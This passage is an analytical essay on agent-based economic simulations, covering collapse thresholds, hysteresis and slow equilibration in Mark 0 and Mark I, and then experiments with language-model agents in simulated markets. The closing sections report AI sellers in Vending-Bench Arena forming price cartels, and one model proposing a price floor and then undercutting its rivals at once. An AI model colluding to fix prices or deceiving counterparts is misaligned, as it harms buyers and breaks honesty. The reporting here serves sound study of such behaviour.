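In their 2015 paper on monetary policy, Gualdi and colleagues gave Mark 0 a central bank that raises the interest rate when inflation or employment is above target and lowers it when they are below. Firms in debt respond to the real interest rate, which is the rate minus inflation. If the real rate reaches 8% a year, a firm whose debt equals its wage bill stops hiring and fires workers at twice the usual speed.

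With R = 2, Θ = 2 and a constant interest rate of 2%, unemployment was about 33%. The central bank aimed for 5%, and with a reaction strength of 0.5 it got unemployment down to about 7%. At a strength of 1, the economy went through large booms and busts, with roughly one cycle every four years if a step is a month. Unemployment also had even larger spikes, but much less often. The central bank responds to averages over the previous four or five steps, so a strong response may arrive too late and overshoot.

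The safe strength of the central bank's reaction depends on how far the economy is from a phase boundary. With a debt limit of 3 instead of 2, large swings began only when the reaction strength reached about 1.3. When R was low enough, no reaction could restore employment, because firms cut production so quickly that they never needed credit, and a lower interest rate made no difference to them.

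The standard models used by central banks, known as dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, support the opposite policy. In those models, a weak reaction leads to instability and a strong one prevents it, because people foresee the central bank's response and adjust in advance. Firms in Mark 0 look only at the past and present. Gualdi and colleagues say that only evidence can settle which assumption is closer to reality. A market operator who wants to stabilise trading among AI agents would also need evidence, since a language model that reads the operator's rules might anticipate an intervention or might only react to recent prices.

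### Shocks without recovery

Bouchaud (2026), in *Non-Equilibrium Economics*, illustrates bistability with a restaurant that people like more when it is full. Suppose everyone would pay up to 10 to eat there if it were empty and up to 30 if it were full. At a price of 20, a full restaurant stays full and an empty one stays empty. If the owner gradually raises the price, the restaurant stays full until the price passes 30, then empties. The owner then has to cut the price below 10 to fill it again, which is an example of hysteresis.

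The most profitable price is just below the collapse threshold of 30. Bouchaud points out that this kind of collapse comes without early warning, so an owner who looks for the best price by trial and error may not learn where the threshold is until the price has crossed it.

Sharma, Bouchaud and colleagues (2020), in *V-, U-, L- or W-shaped economic recovery after COVID-19*, found similar behaviour in Mark 0. They started with a healthy economy of 10,000 firms, with R = 2 and a debt limit of 3. The average firm owed about one month's wages. To imitate a lockdown, they reduced household spending and productivity for three, six or nine months, then returned both to normal.

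A small difference in the size of the shock could determine whether the economy recovered. When a six-month shock cut the share of money that households spent by 30%, the economy recovered quickly if productivity also fell by 10%, but didn't recover before the simulation ended if productivity fell by 20%. Sharma and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each combination of shock sizes and found an abrupt boundary between the two outcomes. When only spending fell, the boundary was at a drop of about 50% for a three-month shock and about 40% for a six- or nine-month shock.

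Unemployment stayed low during some three-month shocks and rose only after they ended. An evaluator who stopped the simulation when the shock ended would have concluded that the economy was resilient.

Sharma and colleagues then tested several policies against a more severe shock, which cut spending by 30% and productivity by 50%. With no policy, output fell by two-thirds and stayed low. The policies had these effects:

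| Policy | Three-month shock | Nine-month shock |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited credit for firms, ending with the shock | Quick recovery | Firms fail when the credit ends, and the depression continues |
| The same credit, plus a one-time 50% increase in household savings | Quick recovery | Recovery, with a second, milder slump in some runs |
| Unlimited credit, then a gradual return to the normal debt limit | Quick recovery | Output is back to normal when the shock ends |

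The gradual policy set the debt limit at 25% above the average firm's debt ratio, so only the most indebted firms failed. It had to stay in place for almost seven years after the nine-month shock, and inflation rose from about 1.3% to about 3% a year. Ending support as soon as the shock ended did not work because firms had survived only by borrowing, and the normal limit then applied to all of them at once.

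After the paper appeared, inflation did rise in many real economies. Bouchaud thinks Mark 0 captured part of the reason, but writes that it would be "preposterous" to claim the model predicted the rise. A single match in the direction of inflation is weak evidence, especially since Sharma and colleagues had not fitted the model to any particular country.

### Is the depression permanent?

The economy in these simulations looks bistable because it can end up healthy or depressed under the same conditions. The depression sustains itself because households have no savings left, so they buy little and firms keep failing. The failures also raise interest rates on loans, which hurts the remaining firms.

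However, the depression may only be metastable, meaning that it would eventually end by itself. Sharma and colleagues found that it could last for decades of simulated time, but they left open whether it would ever end without intervention. They suggest that a recovery might begin in a small part of the economy and spread. If so, a government might be able to start one deliberately. Gualdi and colleagues found earlier that the long-run state of Mark 0 doesn't depend on how it starts. If that holds for this version, it also suggests that the depression would eventually end. People living through those decades, or running a shorter test, would still see no recovery.

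Other models produce long depressions through a loss of confidence. In *Confidence Collapse in a Multi-Household, Self-Reflexive DSGE Model* (2019), households spend less if total spending has recently been low. Weak feedback of this kind causes no crises, and stronger feedback causes short ones. If the feedback is stronger still, a mild shock can move the economy into a long-lasting state of low output. *Economic Crises in a Model with Capital Scarcity and Self-Reflexive Confidence* (2021) adds machinery and other capital to this model. Periods of low output can then last orders of magnitude longer, because investment dries up and the economy lacks the capital to recover even when confidence returns.

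An economy can also become vulnerable to a shock without any visible sign. Bouchaud describes a version of Mark 0 in which firms raise prices and wages by more than the inflation they expect. Inflation can stay steady as long as people trust the central bank to meet its target, but a strong enough shock destroys that trust and pushes the economy into hyperinflation.

A market that appears to have settled may still change state without an outside shock. Bouchaud's 2026 review describes a model in which people's average belief about an event affects how likely it is, as when pessimism about business helps cause a recession. People learn from what happens and discount older experience at a rate λ. Their average belief seems to converge, but sudden reversals continue at a rate of roughly λe<sup>−A/λ</sup>, where A is a constant.

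For illustration, if A = 1 and there is no other constant factor, a reversal happens about once every 740 steps at λ = 0.2 (a memory of about 5 steps) and about once every 220,000 steps at λ = 0.1 (a memory of about 10 steps). If AI traders behaved this way, a longer memory could make reversals too rare to appear in any practical test, though they would still be possible.

Bouchaud calls all these models plausible scenarios and says there is no "smoking gun" connecting them to real economic crises. The models show that such failures can arise from ordinary-looking rules, but not how often they do.

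### What a short run would record

Between waves of bankruptcies, unemployment in Mark 0 is close to zero, so a run shorter than the gap between waves may show only a healthy economy. In the hypothetical example where a firm takes 300 steps to reach its limit, a 200-step run that starts with new firms would probably show no crisis. Repeating the short run would hardly help, because each repeat would probably also end before the crisis.

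Tracking debt would reveal the problem much sooner. Gualdi and colleagues measured firms' total debt as a share of all money on deposit. This share stabilizes in the full-employment and residual-unemployment phases, but in the crisis phase it repeatedly builds up and then falls as firms go bankrupt. If debt is still rising when a run ends, low unemployment is a poor guide to what comes next.

The same check would have missed the economies that failed to recover from a lockdown, because their average debt before the shock was steady at about a third of the limit. An evaluator can find that weakness only by disturbing the economy and watching it until well after the disturbance ends.

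## Why simulated economies take so long to settle

The simulated economy Mark I settles within about 100 steps when it is well below its collapse threshold. Near the threshold, it sometimes still hadn't settled after 50,000 steps, the number that Gualdi and colleagues discarded from the start of every run. If a step is a quarter of a year, 50,000 steps is 12,500 years.

This is why some of their averages for interest rates between 2.1% and 3.1% show intermediate unemployment. Long-run unemployment jumps as the interest rate rises, but the averages alone make the increase look gradual. Gualdi and colleagues avoided mistaking the jump for a gradual increase by also estimating how long the economy takes to settle at each rate.

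Part of the delay comes from how slowly firms adjust. They change their prices and output by at most a fraction γ per step, and below the threshold the equilibration time grows roughly as 1/γ, so halving γ roughly doubles the wait. Luo, MacKay and Chater (2024), in *Tests of thermal macroeconomic theory on simulated micro-economies*, found a similar effect in much simpler economies, where agents only exchange money and goods. When the agents carried out just a tenth of each exchange, settling took ten times as long. But γ was the same at every interest rate in Mark I, so it can't explain why settling takes so much longer near the threshold.

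### A random walk with a vanishing bias

The slow convergence can be explained using Mark 0, the simplified version of Mark I. In this model, savings adjust within a step or two, and prices take about 1/γ steps, which is 10 if γ is 0.1. Employment can take thousands of steps because nothing pulls it back to a particular level.

Employment follows a random walk, meaning that it changes by a random amount each step and the changes add up. The walk is biased upward if R, the ratio of hiring speed to firing speed, is above the threshold R<sub>c</sub>, and downward if R is below it. As R approaches R<sub>c</sub>, the bias shrinks to zero, so the economy takes longer to reach either full employment or collapse.

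Gualdi and colleagues don't say how fast the slide is, but their one-firm version allows a rough estimate. The figures in the rest of this example come from that estimate, not from their paper. In this version, buyers don't react to price differences (β = 0), and the price moves randomly around 1. For small γ, the price is below 1 about half the time, and its average distance from 1 is γ/3. Growth while the price is low therefore adds about η<sub>+</sub>γ/6 per step to the logarithm of output, and shrinkage while the price is high subtracts about η<sub>−</sub>γ/6. The net change is about (γη<sub>−</sub>/6)(R − 1) per step.

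This leaves out the two small effects that make unmet orders slightly larger than unsold goods. They move the balance point from 1 to R<sub>c</sub>, which is about 1 − 2γ here, so

average change in log output per step ≈ (γη<sub>−</sub>/6)(R − R<sub>c</sub>).

Suppose γ and η<sub>−</sub> are both 0.1. If R is 0.1 below R<sub>c</sub>, output shrinks by about 0.017% per step and takes about 4,200 steps to halve. After 365 steps, the length of a run in *Agent Bazaar*, output has fallen by only about 6%. If R is 0.01 below R<sub>c</sub>, output takes about 42,000 steps to halve and falls by about 0.6% in 365 steps. In the earlier example with 1,000 workers, 1% of jobs were lost per step because firms reacted faster and their orders differed from their output by 10%.

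Random changes also make the slide hard to see. When R is 0.1 below R<sub>c</sub>, a typical random change in output is about 0.35% per step, or twenty times the average loss. Random changes partly cancel out, so their total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the slide grows in direct proportion to the number of steps. After 365 steps, the slide has lowered output by 6%, but random changes have typically moved it about 7% in either direction, so nearly one run in five would end with more output than it started with.

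The slide exceeds the typical random change after about 440 steps if R is 0.1 below R<sub>c</sub>, and after about 48,000 steps if R is 0.01 below. When R is ten times closer to the threshold, the collapse is ten times slower, but it takes about a hundred times as long to become noticeable in a single run. An evaluator can reduce the noise by averaging many runs, but this doesn't make each economy collapse any sooner.

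The full model has many firms, and the slide is faster when buyers are choosier. By the same reasoning, the slide is about three times as fast at β = 2 for the same distance from the threshold. These differences change the numbers but not the pattern, because the bias still vanishes at R<sub>c</sub>.

### Drifting, waiting and never settling

Systems that do have an equilibrium to return to also settle more slowly near a threshold, an effect called critical slowing down. Bouchaud illustrates this with the equation dx/dt = −κx + noise, where x is the distance from equilibrium and κ is the strength of the pull back towards it. The system recovers from a disturbance in a time of about 1/κ, and the variance of its fluctuations is σ²/2κ, where σ measures the noise. If κ falls to a tenth of its value, recovery takes ten times as long and the variance is ten times as large.

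Bouchaud describes the same behaviour in a model of firms that buy inputs from one another. Beyond a certain point, the economy has no equilibrium in which every firm has positive output and prices. As the economy approaches that point, the time it takes to reach equilibrium grows without limit.

A metastable state, by contrast, lasts a long time because only a rare run of chance events ends it, and the change can come without any visible trend beforehand. Bouchaud's example is diamond, which should eventually turn into graphite but does so extremely slowly.

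The wait can depend exponentially on conditions, as with the sudden reversals of belief described earlier. Bouchaud notes that the probability of a crisis also depends exponentially on conditions in *Confidence Collapse in a Multi-Household, Self-Reflexive DSGE Model*. The sliding economy is less sensitive, taking ten times as long to collapse when it is ten times closer to the threshold.

A system that isn't ergodic can settle quickly and still mislead an observer. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) simulated 500,000 people who repeatedly forecast whether an event will happen. The true probability of the event is the average of everyone's forecasts. People start with random beliefs and learn from what happens, giving the observation in round t a weight of 1/t, so later observations count less.

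Almost all disagreement disappeared within 75 rounds, but the agents agreed on a different probability in each run, depending on which events occurred early. A single run would look settled however long it continued, so it would take a second run to show that the outcome could have been different.

*Thermal Macroeconomics* (2024) gives an even simpler example, an economy of islands with no contact between them. Money never moves from one island to another, so the total on each island never changes.

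Bouchaud and Farmer then changed their model so that people die and are replaced by newcomers with random beliefs, and everyone gives the latest observation a fixed weight λ. This makes the system ergodic, because the newcomers slowly pull the average belief back towards 50%. But with a step of one week and an average remaining life of about 50 years, the effect of the starting point lasts on the order of 50 years. They call such a system quasi-non-ergodic, meaning that it is ergodic only over times longer than an observer's life.

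The people in this system can barely detect the pull that eventually settles it. They learn mainly from about the last 50 weeks. According to Bouchaud and Farmer's formulas, if the true probability is 70%, ignoring the newcomers makes forecasts about 0.4 percentage points too high on average. The typical random error is about 4.6 points, more than ten times as large, so someone who studied a year of data would reasonably conclude that nothing was pulling opinion in either direction.

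Some simulated economies never settle. In a more realistic version of the firm network, with inventories and goods that can spoil, the economy may collapse, reach equilibrium (possibly after a very long time), or fluctuate forever. An equilibrium exists in all three cases, but the economy can't always reach it.

Bouchaud also describes a game in which many players repeatedly choose between two actions, learning from past rewards that depend on what the others did. Even though the rules never change, the players may get stuck in a poor outcome, cycle, or keep changing their choices at an ever slower rate. Longer memories help them learn, and strong reactions to recent rewards lead to cycles or chaos.

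It is therefore safest to specify a period when saying that a simulation has settled. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020) defines a model as being in statistical equilibrium during a given window if its output is stationary there, which roughly means that its average and the pattern of its fluctuations don't change. The paper calls the equilibrium absorbing only if this remains true however far the window extends. An evaluator can observe equilibrium in a window, but needs an argument about the model to show that it will last.

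### Which statistics settle

Different measurements from the same simulation can settle at very different speeds. Schwartz and Kirstein (2022), in *Time is limited on the road to asymptopia*, give the example of a random walk. The size of its steps settles, so one long run is enough to measure it, but its position never does, so its average position differs from one long run to the next.

Schwartz and Kirstein tested this in two simulated financial markets. Both contain fundamentalists, who expect the price to return to some underlying value, and chartists, who follow trends or the mood of other traders. Schwartz and Kirstein recorded 18 statistics about returns, the changes in price from one step to the next. They simulated runs of 10,000, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million steps, with 5,000 runs of each length.

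The average size of a return was accurate even in the shortest runs. Kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are, was harder to estimate. In one of the markets it averaged 0.82 across the runs of 10,000 steps, compared with 0.86 in the longest runs, and individual short runs typically differed from one another by about 0.14. Large price changes tend to follow large price changes in these markets, and a measure of how much this effect persists over 100 steps was about 8% too low in the short runs.

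Averaging 5,000 short runs almost eliminates random error, so the remaining gaps are mostly due to the length of the runs, and adding more runs of the same length would not remove them. If a step is a trading day, 10,000 steps represent about 40 years.

In a second test, Schwartz and Kirstein compared a single run of 400,000 steps with ten runs of 40,000. The average size of returns, their variance and one measure of extreme returns came close to their long-run values. Kurtosis and the measures of how long large price changes persist were still somewhat biased, and the bias was worse with the ten shorter runs.

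The correlation between one return and the next was so erratic that Schwartz and Kirstein thought it probably didn't converge. This may be partly because they measured its error relative to the true value. In one market that value is only about −0.0002, so even a tiny absolute error is a large relative one. The typical error in a run of 10,000 steps was about 0.01. If the error shrinks with the square root of the run's length, reducing it to a tenth of the true value would take about 2.5 billion steps. The statistic does settle, but far too slowly for a relative measure to be useful.

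Schwartz and Kirstein also tried to recover the known settings of each market from simulated data. They kept the total number of steps fixed and divided it in different ways. The table shows the remaining mismatch between the simulated statistics and their targets, where lower is better:

| Runs | Market with 3 settings | Market with 7 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of 400,000 steps | 400 | 747 |
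| 10 runs of 40,000 steps | 424 | 830 |
| 20 runs of 20,000 steps | 505 | 964 |
| 40 runs of 10,000 steps | 949 | 1,482 |

The ten runs did almost as well as the single long one and took about a third of the computing time, because a computer can work on several runs at once. Twenty runs of 40,000 steps did better than the single long run and took two-thirds of the time. Schwartz and Kirstein therefore recommend combining run length with repetition, as long as the individual runs aren't too short. They tested only two markets, so 40,000 steps isn't a general minimum.

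An average can be slow to settle even when the economy itself is not. Luo and colleagues simulated 100 agents with 5,000 units of money between them. When two agents meet, they pool their money and goods and redivide them at random, favoring divisions that both like. In the long run, each agent should hold 50 units of money on average.

Luo and colleagues tracked the average amount of money one agent had held since the start of the run. Its distance from 50 shrank in proportion to t<sup>−1/2</sup>, where t is the length of the run, so reducing that distance to a tenth takes a hundred times as many steps. They found the same pattern when agents met only two neighbours and when they traded only 10% of their money at each meeting.

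The distribution of money across all 100 agents settled long before one agent's average became accurate. The distribution's distance from its long-run form fell by almost two-thirds every hundred or so meetings, or about two per agent, until only small random fluctuations remained.

Luo and colleagues point out that a steady system and one that repeats a cycle can have the same time average. If unemployment is zero for nine years and 50% in the tenth, and this pattern repeats, the long-run average is a stable 5%.

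### When the rules change first

In Gualdi and colleagues' Mark 0 model, a healthy economy with variable wages and a γ of 10% takes about 200 steps to settle from an arbitrary starting state. If each step is a quarter of a year, that is 50 years.

Gualdi and colleagues see no reason to think that the rules firms and households follow would stay the same for that long. A real economy may therefore never reach the settled state its current rules would eventually produce, because the rules change first. In that case, they write, studying the settled state "might be completely irrelevant" for understanding the real economy, which could be in a "perpetual transient". They also call this "non ergodic", but it differs from the belief model in which every run settles on its own value, because an economy in a perpetual transient might well be ergodic if its rules stopped changing.

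The 50-year figure is uncertain. Later work on Mark 0 treats a step as a month, which would reduce it to about 17 years. But Gualdi and colleagues consider 10% rather large for γ and suggest a few per cent is reasonable for a quarterly step. If the equilibration time grows as 1/γ here too, a γ of 3% would increase it to almost 170 years. Even 17 years is long enough for major changes in technology, lending and regulation.

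The argument depends on whether the economy settles faster than its rules change. Economists who assume that people eventually learn to make accurate forecasts face the same difficulty. Bouchaud quotes a standard defence of their assumption, that people can learn this if the environment remains stationary for long enough. He asks whether "long enough" means days or centuries, and whether any real economy stays the same for that long.

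AI markets can have much shorter steps, so some may have time to settle while others may not. Sellers that change prices once a minute complete 200 steps in less than four hours and 42,000 steps in about 29 days. If their developers update them every few months, such a market could settle, or finish a slow collapse, between updates. If the sellers change prices once a day, 200 steps take more than six months, and developers may update the sellers before then.

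One solution is to make the model include how the rules change. The settled state of that larger model would be meaningful, but the modeller would need to know how all the important rules evolve. Gualdi and colleagues expect fitting a model to past data on the whole economy would usually fail, partly because people change their behaviour when policies change.

Even if the real economy never settles, they still consider the models useful for finding scenarios against which a government can test its policies. This defence doesn't require the economy to reach its long-run state, because a collapse that would take 50 years to complete can cause great harm in its first ten.

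If how an economy changes matters more than where it settles, its starting state matters too. Modellers often choose an arbitrary initial state and discard the early steps to remove its influence. That is reasonable when they want to know where the economy settles. But to learn what might happen over the next ten years, they need to start from a state that resembles the present economy, including less visible quantities such as debts and savings.

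Policy institutions have increasingly adopted these models, according to *BeforeIT.jl*. Some researchers now study the transient directly. In *Statistical Model Checking of the Keynes+Schumpeter Model*, Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026) examined unemployment and economic growth in a large simulated economy over 600 steps, after a warm-up period. They changed one parameter at a time and used the same standard of precision throughout. Financial and structural parameters affected the economy's path most, while several of the parameters behind agents' rules of thumb affected it much less.

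## Price wars and bankruptcies among AI sellers

A pricing rule limits firms in Mark 0 to small price changes at each step, but sellers in *Agent Bazaar*, the simulated AI market described at the beginning, can charge whatever they like. Karten and colleagues found that with one language model every seller was still in business after a year, while with another nearly all went bankrupt.

Karten and colleagues call this market "The Crash". Each of its five sellers starts with 500 in cash and pays a 5% daily tax on its cash. About 30 of the 50 shoppers turn up on an average day. They varied how many sellers each shopper compares before buying from the cheapest, and ran the market three times per setting.

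### From undercutting to a single seller

The shopping rule rewards being the cheapest, by however little. If all five prices differ, nobody runs out of stock and each shopper buys one unit, the average number of customers per day works out as follows:

| Seller | Shoppers compare 1 | Shoppers compare 3 | Shoppers compare 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 6 | 18 | 30 |
| Second cheapest | 6 | 9 | 0 |
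| Third cheapest | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Fourth cheapest | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Most expensive | 6 | 0 | 0 |

When each shopper compares three sellers, the two most expensive sellers in the market get no customers, because any group of three includes someone cheaper. Either seller can undercut its rivals, who can then do the same. Once prices fall below the unit cost of 1, every sale loses money, but a seller that keeps its price higher may sell nothing.

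Sellers can't hold out for long. One that buys and sells nothing loses 2 in overheads and 25 in tax on the first day, and goes bankrupt on day 51. (The earlier example of a firm that lasted 250 days ignored the tax.)

The first failures increase price competition among the remaining sellers. Once two of the five have failed, a shopper who compares three sellers is comparing all of them, so the cheapest gets every customer. When only one seller is left, it can raise its price because no other seller can undercut it.

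With shoppers comparing three sellers and no special instructions to the firms, Karten and colleagues got these results:

| Model running the firms | Share of firms that went bankrupt | Final average price (unit cost = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.67 | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.00 | 1.94 |

A failure rate of 0.87 means that 13 of the 15 Gemini firms failed across three runs of five firms each. Only two survived, so at least one run ended with no sellers. Shoppers gained little from the price war in the end, because the surviving Gemini and GPT firms charged far more than the Sonnet firms did.

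The Sonnet firms kept their prices almost constant without being told to, but they may have had little cash in reserve. At a price of 1.94, a firm with a fifth of the customers earns about 5.6 a day before overheads and tax. Its cash would settle at about 73, where overheads and tax equal its earnings, and it could then survive only about 20 days without customers. The tax halves any surplus in about two weeks, so a year is long enough for the firms' finances to settle, provided that their pricing doesn't change. Three healthy runs still can't rule out an occasional collapse.

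All three models faced the same market, so Karten and colleagues conclude that the risk of a crash depends on how a model sets prices as well as on the market. This makes thresholds harder to find. An economist who has tested interest rates of 1.9% and 2.1% has some idea what to expect at 2%, but there is no similar scale for placing a new language model relative to Gemini and Sonnet.

### Sellers with instructions to hold their prices

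Karten and colleagues then turned some of the sellers into "stabilizing firms". They instructed these firms never to sell below cost (including overheads), not to follow rivals' price cuts, and to buy only as much stock as they expected to sell. Each stabilizing firm also reviewed its own most successful days before making a decision.

Adding stabilizing firms worked well when shoppers looked at only one seller. With three stabilizing firms out of five, the bankruptcy rate was 0.20 for Gemini and 0.13 for GPT and Sonnet. When shoppers compared three sellers, the rate with three stabilizing firms was above 0.80 for both Gemini and GPT. Making all five firms stabilizing reduced Gemini's rate to 0.07. GPT did better with no stabilizing firms, at 0.67. That difference may be due to chance, but a firm that holds its price can also lose customers to firms that don't.

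When shoppers compared all five sellers, the remedy failed. Even with five stabilizing firms, more than 65% went bankrupt, whichever model ran them.

This is odd if below-cost selling ruins the firms, because these firms were instructed not to do it. Karten and colleagues say that more comparison intensifies undercutting, and some firms may have ignored their instructions. But the shopping rule alone can cause failures. A minimum price limits how far prices can fall, but it doesn't spread customers among the firms. If one firm charges 1.50 and the other four charge 1.51, the first gets every customer, and the others can go bankrupt within two months without selling anything at a loss. Recording how much each failed firm sold, and at what price, would show which explanation is right.

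In the Sonnet results, no firm failed when shoppers compared three sellers, but most failed when shoppers compared five, even with every firm instructed to hold its price. This looks like a collapse threshold, but failures might instead rise steadily with the number of sellers compared. Karten and colleagues tested only one, three and five sellers, which is too few settings to tell the difference. Testing two and four as well would help only a little.

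A finer test could let some shoppers compare five sellers while the rest compare three, then raise the share who compare five from 0 to 100% in small steps. Each step would need new runs because bankrupt sellers never return, so a market that had already failed couldn't be used to test the next step.

Karten and colleagues mark a "stability threshold" on their charts at a bankruptcy rate of 0.5. This is a cutoff for judging whether an outcome counts as stable, and it doesn't identify a condition at which the market's behaviour changes.

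### Training a small model to avoid the crash

Because instructions had proved fragile, Karten and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to play the stabilizing firms. A fixed copy of the original model ran the rival firms. As the trained model's results improved, the training included markets with fewer stabilizing firms.

The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and the average price settled near 2. The survival rate of the untrained rivals also rose, from 0% to 68%. Karten and colleagues think the trained firms kept the others from driving prices down.

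They also ranked 20 models on a score that combines stability, resistance to fraud, market survival and profit, and includes results from a second simulated market with dishonest used-car sellers. The trained model came first with 0.79, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT 5.4 at 0.38. Model size was a poor predictor of the score, as one model with 405 billion parameters scored only 0.18.

The survival figures come from training episodes of 32 days. With the starting cash and charges of the main experiment, a firm that did nothing would still have about 65 in cash at the end of an episode. Most of the untrained firms failed sooner than an idle firm would have, so their own decisions must have lost them money, by selling too cheaply or buying too much stock. Training evidently corrected much of this. But a firm that survives 32 days may still be running out of cash, so the rise to 87% is weak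 evidence about survival over a year. Karten and colleagues add that they haven't tested the trained model against rivals that keep adapting.

### Is comparing more sellers the same as being more sensitive to price?

Choosier buyers seem to have opposite effects in Mark 0 and *Agent Bazaar*, although both models contain feedback and firms that can fail. In Mark 0, buyers who are more sensitive to price (a higher β) lower the threshold R<sub>c</sub>, which protects the economy from collapse. In *Agent Bazaar*, more firms go out of business when shoppers compare more sellers.

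But customers respond much more strongly to price in *Agent Bazaar* than in Mark 0. When shoppers in *Agent Bazaar* compare three sellers, the cheapest gets three times the average number of customers, even if its price is only 1% below average. Producing that effect in Mark 0 would take a β of about 110, but the formula for R<sub>c</sub> matched the simulations only up to a β of about 4.

The failures also differ, because R<sub>c</sub> concerns employment among firms that can borrow without limit, while *Agent Bazaar* counts bankruptcies among firms that can't borrow at all. The protection in Mark 0 also comes from households' savings, and the shoppers in *Agent Bazaar* have no wages or savings.

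Mark I is a closer match, because its households shop almost exactly like *Agent Bazaar* shoppers who compare three sellers. Comparing more firms protected that economy, which collapsed at a lower interest rate when households compared fewer. Comparing more sellers can therefore have opposite effects even when the shopping rules are similar.

Several differences could explain this:

- Households in Mark I earn their money from the firms, while shoppers in *Agent Bazaar* bring theirs from outside.
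- A Mark I household goes on to a more expensive firm if the cheapest has sold out.
- New firms replace bankrupt ones in Mark I.
- Firms in Mark I change their prices by at most 10% per step, while an AI seller can halve its price overnight.

Rerunning *Agent Bazaar* with sellers that use Mark I's pricing rule instead of a language model would help identify the cause of the crash. If these sellers still failed when shoppers compared five of them, the structure of the market would be enough to explain it. If they survived, the AI sellers' pricing would be the more likely cause.

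It is also not entirely clear what the experiment varied. Karten and colleagues say the comparison limit restricts how many counterparties each agent can see, and they suggest that sellers compete more aggressively when they see more rivals' prices. If raising the limit also showed sellers more prices, some of the extra bankruptcies might have happened because sellers knew more about their rivals' prices.

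These results therefore neither refute nor support the finding about β in Mark 0. To test the main mechanism of Mark 0, an experimenter would have to measure how quickly AI sellers expand and contract in a market where the sellers' spending supports their customers.

### A trading network that kept going

A market of AI agents can also fail because its members cheat one another. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested this with 18 agents run by the language model DeepSeek-V3. Each agent makes one of three goods, losing 1 point of utility per unit made and gaining 3 per unit consumed of the other two goods. There is no money, so agents barter with seven to nine neighbours. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it or cheat by taking the goods and sending nothing back. Stored goods lose a fifth of their quantity each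 round, which discourages hoarding.

Ng and Shen told every agent to care only about its own total gain. They ran the network once under each of eight sets of rules, for 200 rounds each time. In the basic version, agents could only talk to each other and check their own records of past partners. Starting in round 51, they added programmed cheats in three batches, until cheats made up 47% of all agents.

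The table shows the average gain per honest agent:

| Rule added to the basic version | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 47% cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation: a neutral program carries out the trade if both sides agree | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Rewiring: agents drop neighbours and request new ones | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Governance: an automatic regulator fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
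| None | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator, for a fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions: agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Trade survived under every rule. Ng and Shen's basic version lost only 11% of its gains as the cheats arrived, although they begin by expecting self-interested agents to drift into mutual cheating unless formal rules stop them. The decline was gradual, with no sign of a threshold. Honest agents could recognise a cheat from their records and stop dealing with it. They also couldn't go bankrupt, so a bad round never removed anyone permanently, whereas it can in *Agent Bazaar*.

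Mediation did best, probably because it made cheating impossible in any trade that both sides handed over. Agents used it for 58% of trades.

The worst rules did most of their damage before there were any cheats to punish. In the first 50 rounds, agents who could buy sanctions gained 41% less than those with no added rule. Ng and Shen blame free-riding, in which everybody waits for someone else to pay for the punishment. But if nobody had bought sanctions, the results should have been close to those with no added rule. Agents may instead have punished each other, since each unit spent on a sanction took three from the target. One run per rule isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Differences between runs may be large, since in a later test under mediation, honest agents gained 14% more when saboteurs run by a language model replaced the programmed cheats. The most damaging of six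 saboteur versions reduced gains by 13%, and the market still didn't collapse.

Under the contract rule, agents completed 2,717 trades, 78% fewer than the 12,563 in the basic version. Their gains fell by only 7%, presumably because each trade involved more goods. An evaluator who counted only trades would have wrongly reported a collapse.

### Sellers that agree to keep prices high

AI sellers can also harm buyers by cooperating too closely. The testing company Andon Labs runs a simulation in which a language model manages a vending machine for a year. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500, pays $2 a day for its machine and has to stop if it misses that payment for more than ten days in a row. Vending-Bench Arena is a competitive version in which several models run machines at the same location. They can trade and work together, but Andon Labs scores each one on its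 own money.

Some AI sellers form cartels. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three rivals to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, according to a summary by Claude World. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's successor, Opus 5, proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games.

Prices can fall even after sellers agree to keep them high. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of a game in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost the sellers $1.50. When the other sellers agreed, it immediately cut its own price to $2.14. That was still about 43% above cost, so the undercutting had not yet become ruinous, as it did in *Agent Bazaar*.

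Sellers in the Arena have also stayed profitable without a cartel. In September 2026, Andon Labs reported four games between GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, none of which colluded. The table compares their average final balances with what they earned when they had no competitors:

| Model | Alone | In the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |
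| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |

Competition cost them between 12% and 27% of their final balance, but all three ended far above the $500 they started with.

The contrast with *Agent Bazaar* exists even though the starting cash and daily fee are the same. One likely reason is that the vending business has no daily tax on cash, so an idle owner can pay the fee for 250 days, about five times as long as an idle *Agent Bazaar* firm survives. Vending machine sales also depend on the weather, the season and the day of the week, so a one-cent price cut may not win every customer. The Arena models are also newer and can negotiate with one another. Running the same models in *Agent Bazaar* without the tax, and then with messages allowed, would help separate these causes.

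A change of model version may matter as much as any of these factors. Opus 5 took part in cartels in every game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. The two versions faced different rivals, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, a market operator who had tested only Opus 5 would have prepared for price-fixing, and an update to Opus 5.5 could then have led to competition instead, even if the market's rules stayed the same.

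## Price convergence, bubbles and crashes among AI traders

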